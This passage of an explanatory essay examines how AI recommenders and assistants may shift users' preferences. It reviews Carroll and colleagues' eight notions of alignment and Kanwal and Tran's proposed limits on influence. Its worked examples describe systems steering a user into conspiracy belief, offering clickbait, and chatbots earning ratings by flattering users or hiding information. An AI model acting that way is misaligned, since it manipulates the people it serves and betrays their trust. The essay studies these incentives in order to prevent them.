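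They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach. In their example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original wants, and each later one scores +100 by his new wants. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. After n rounds, the total from exposing him is

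−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which is positive from the third round on. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he goes along will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three rounds ahead. They prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average long-run score could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then a system that looks far enough ahead will bring the change about.

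Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem, because some ways of influencing users work immediately. *Clickbait*, a link with a misleadingly exciting headline, gets a click now but makes the user trust the system less later. A system that considers only the next step will offer clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count. To apply them to the trombonist, suppose the trombone is worth 2 by her present wants and the trumpet is worth 5 by the wants she would have after the steering. If the assistant does nothing, she has a 10 per cent chance of learning the trumpet by herself, and goes on wanting it. Ending up with neither instrument is worth 0.

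| What the assistant does | Value by her present wants | Value by the wants steering would give her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Helps her try for the trumpet | 3 | 1.5 |
| Steers her towards the trombone | 2 | 8 |

The next table treats each outcome as a single score and assumes that helping her doesn't change what she wants.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | What the assistant should do |
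|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Steer (8 against 3) |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Steer (8 against 3) |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Help (3 against 2) |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Help (3 against 2) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how her wants develop | Help, since steering is forbidden |
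| Myopic reward | The person now, considering only the next step | Steer if the first step pleases her more than helping would |
| Privileged reward | Whichever set of wants the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants she could have | Either help or steer |

Designers of recommendation systems often use something like real-time reward when they maximise clicks. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary chatbot training to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn better ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them, as well as by being right.

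Initial reward protects the trombonist from the steering only because the assistant arrived before she adapted. The woman who has already come to believe that education is not for her would start with that preference, and the assistant would keep serving it even if she later changed her mind. It might even try to change her mind back. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he met the system, initial reward would favour keeping him one.

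Maximizing initial reward can also make people miserable. In an example based on one of Parfit's, Derek wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The assistant should push him into it and keep him there if it goes by his initial wants, even though every further step as a poet would score −10 by the wants he would then have.

The two notions that refer to life without the system have trouble with adaptation for a different reason, which is that people also adapt without the system. We supposed that the trombonist, left alone, would keep longing for the trumpet, but in the original story she lost interest on her own. If the assistant could predict this, then under natural shifts reward it would evaluate her options by the wants she was going to have, and the trombone would win by 8 to 1.5. Likewise, if poverty would have led a woman to expect little anyway, these notions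 treat her low expectations as the natural course of events.

ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants the person could have. It also rules out a policy if another that meets this requirement is better by some of these wants and worse by none. Helping and steering both pass. Steering passes because even now the trombonist values a trombone at 2 and a one-in-ten chance of the trumpet at only 1. If the trombone were worth 0 to her now, steering would fail. For Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that passes, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings.

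The rule extends Pettigrew's test for *nudges*, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Pettigrew asks whether the person would judge the nudge beneficial both before and after being nudged. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein ask only whether she would judge it beneficial afterwards, which makes it much easier for an adapted preference to justify the influence that produced it.

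Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples prove that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people or rule out a better notion. They also assume that the system knows what the person wants and how her wants would change, whereas real systems would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants should count.

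A theory based only on the scores may be impossible anyway. They point out that the same scores can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose Bob dislikes opera, and the system plays it to him until he loves it. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy theory example. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to know what he came to love and how the system got him to love it, including whether it deceived him. His own view of the influence matters too, but the model counts it only insofar as it affects how he scores what happens. They suggest that letting people evaluate changes in their wants directly might capture autonomy better.

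Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a way to remove the incentive without deciding whose evaluation counts. The system would rank outcomes within each task but would not compare outcomes across tasks. If the trombonist asked for help with the trumpet, it would look for the best way to help, regardless of the 8 it could have scored by getting her to ask about trombones. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale. The approach would also do little for broad requests. If she asked the assistant to make her happy with her music, the 3 and the 8 would belong to the same task, so the system would still compare them.

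### How much influence is too much?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should therefore regulate this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They cite several studies as evidence that the problem already exists. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people randomly assigned to stop using Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Other research found that recommendation systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and that writers and artists who used generative AI did better individually but produced less varied work as a group.

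These findings are weaker evidence about preferences than they may appear. What people express in a post isn't the same as what they want, and an experiment with so many participants can detect very small effects. The second experiment tested Facebook as a whole rather than its recommendations specifically. People who consume what a system shows them may be making the best of poor options, like the tenant with a poor choice of flats. A better test would randomly assign people different recommendations for several months, let them all choose from the same full range of options, and repeat the choice after the recommendations had stopped.

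Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. At least two of them would do little to stop the assistant from steering the trombonist. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values, and steering reduces such conflict, as sour grapes did for the fox. *Reflective endorsement* requires that she not regret what happened, judged by the wants she ends up with, and by then she will be content with her trombone.

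Two others offer more protection. *Epistemic integrity* requires that the system not worsen the factual errors behind a person's wants. It would stop the assistant from exaggerating how many trumpeters give up, but not from dwelling on the real merits of trombones. *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This would favour telling her about the exercises and widening the options of the women who used the careers assistant.

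The remaining constraint, *bounded influence*, limits the gap between what a person wants at each time and what she would have wanted under some baseline, such as life without the system. Kanwal and Tran limit both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Suppose the assistant raises the value of the trombone to her from 2 to 8, by 1 a month, when it would otherwise have stayed at 2. The monthly gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. The assistant would exceed a limit of 10 on the sum in the fifth month, and a limit of 2 on each gap in the third.

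The limit on each gap is meant to control how fast a person's wants change, but as written it controls how far they change. It would allow an overnight jump of 2 but not a drift of 3 over ten years. Limiting the speed would require comparing each month's gap with the previous month's.

The choice of baseline is a more serious difficulty. If influence is measured against life without the system, an assistant that interests a woman in university for the first time uses up some of its permitted influence, while one that leaves unchanged her belief that education is not for people like her uses none. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or other structural harm. They suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, but it would then depend on what the tutor thinks women should study.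 Designers, like Khader and Nussbaum, can't avoid making some judgement about what is good for the woman.

They can still make the influence easier for her to resist. The assistant could show her a course she can attend, explain why it is showing it to her, and accept a refusal. Its designers could also give it the same reward whether she accepts or refuses, so that it has no incentive to make her want the course or to make her content without it.
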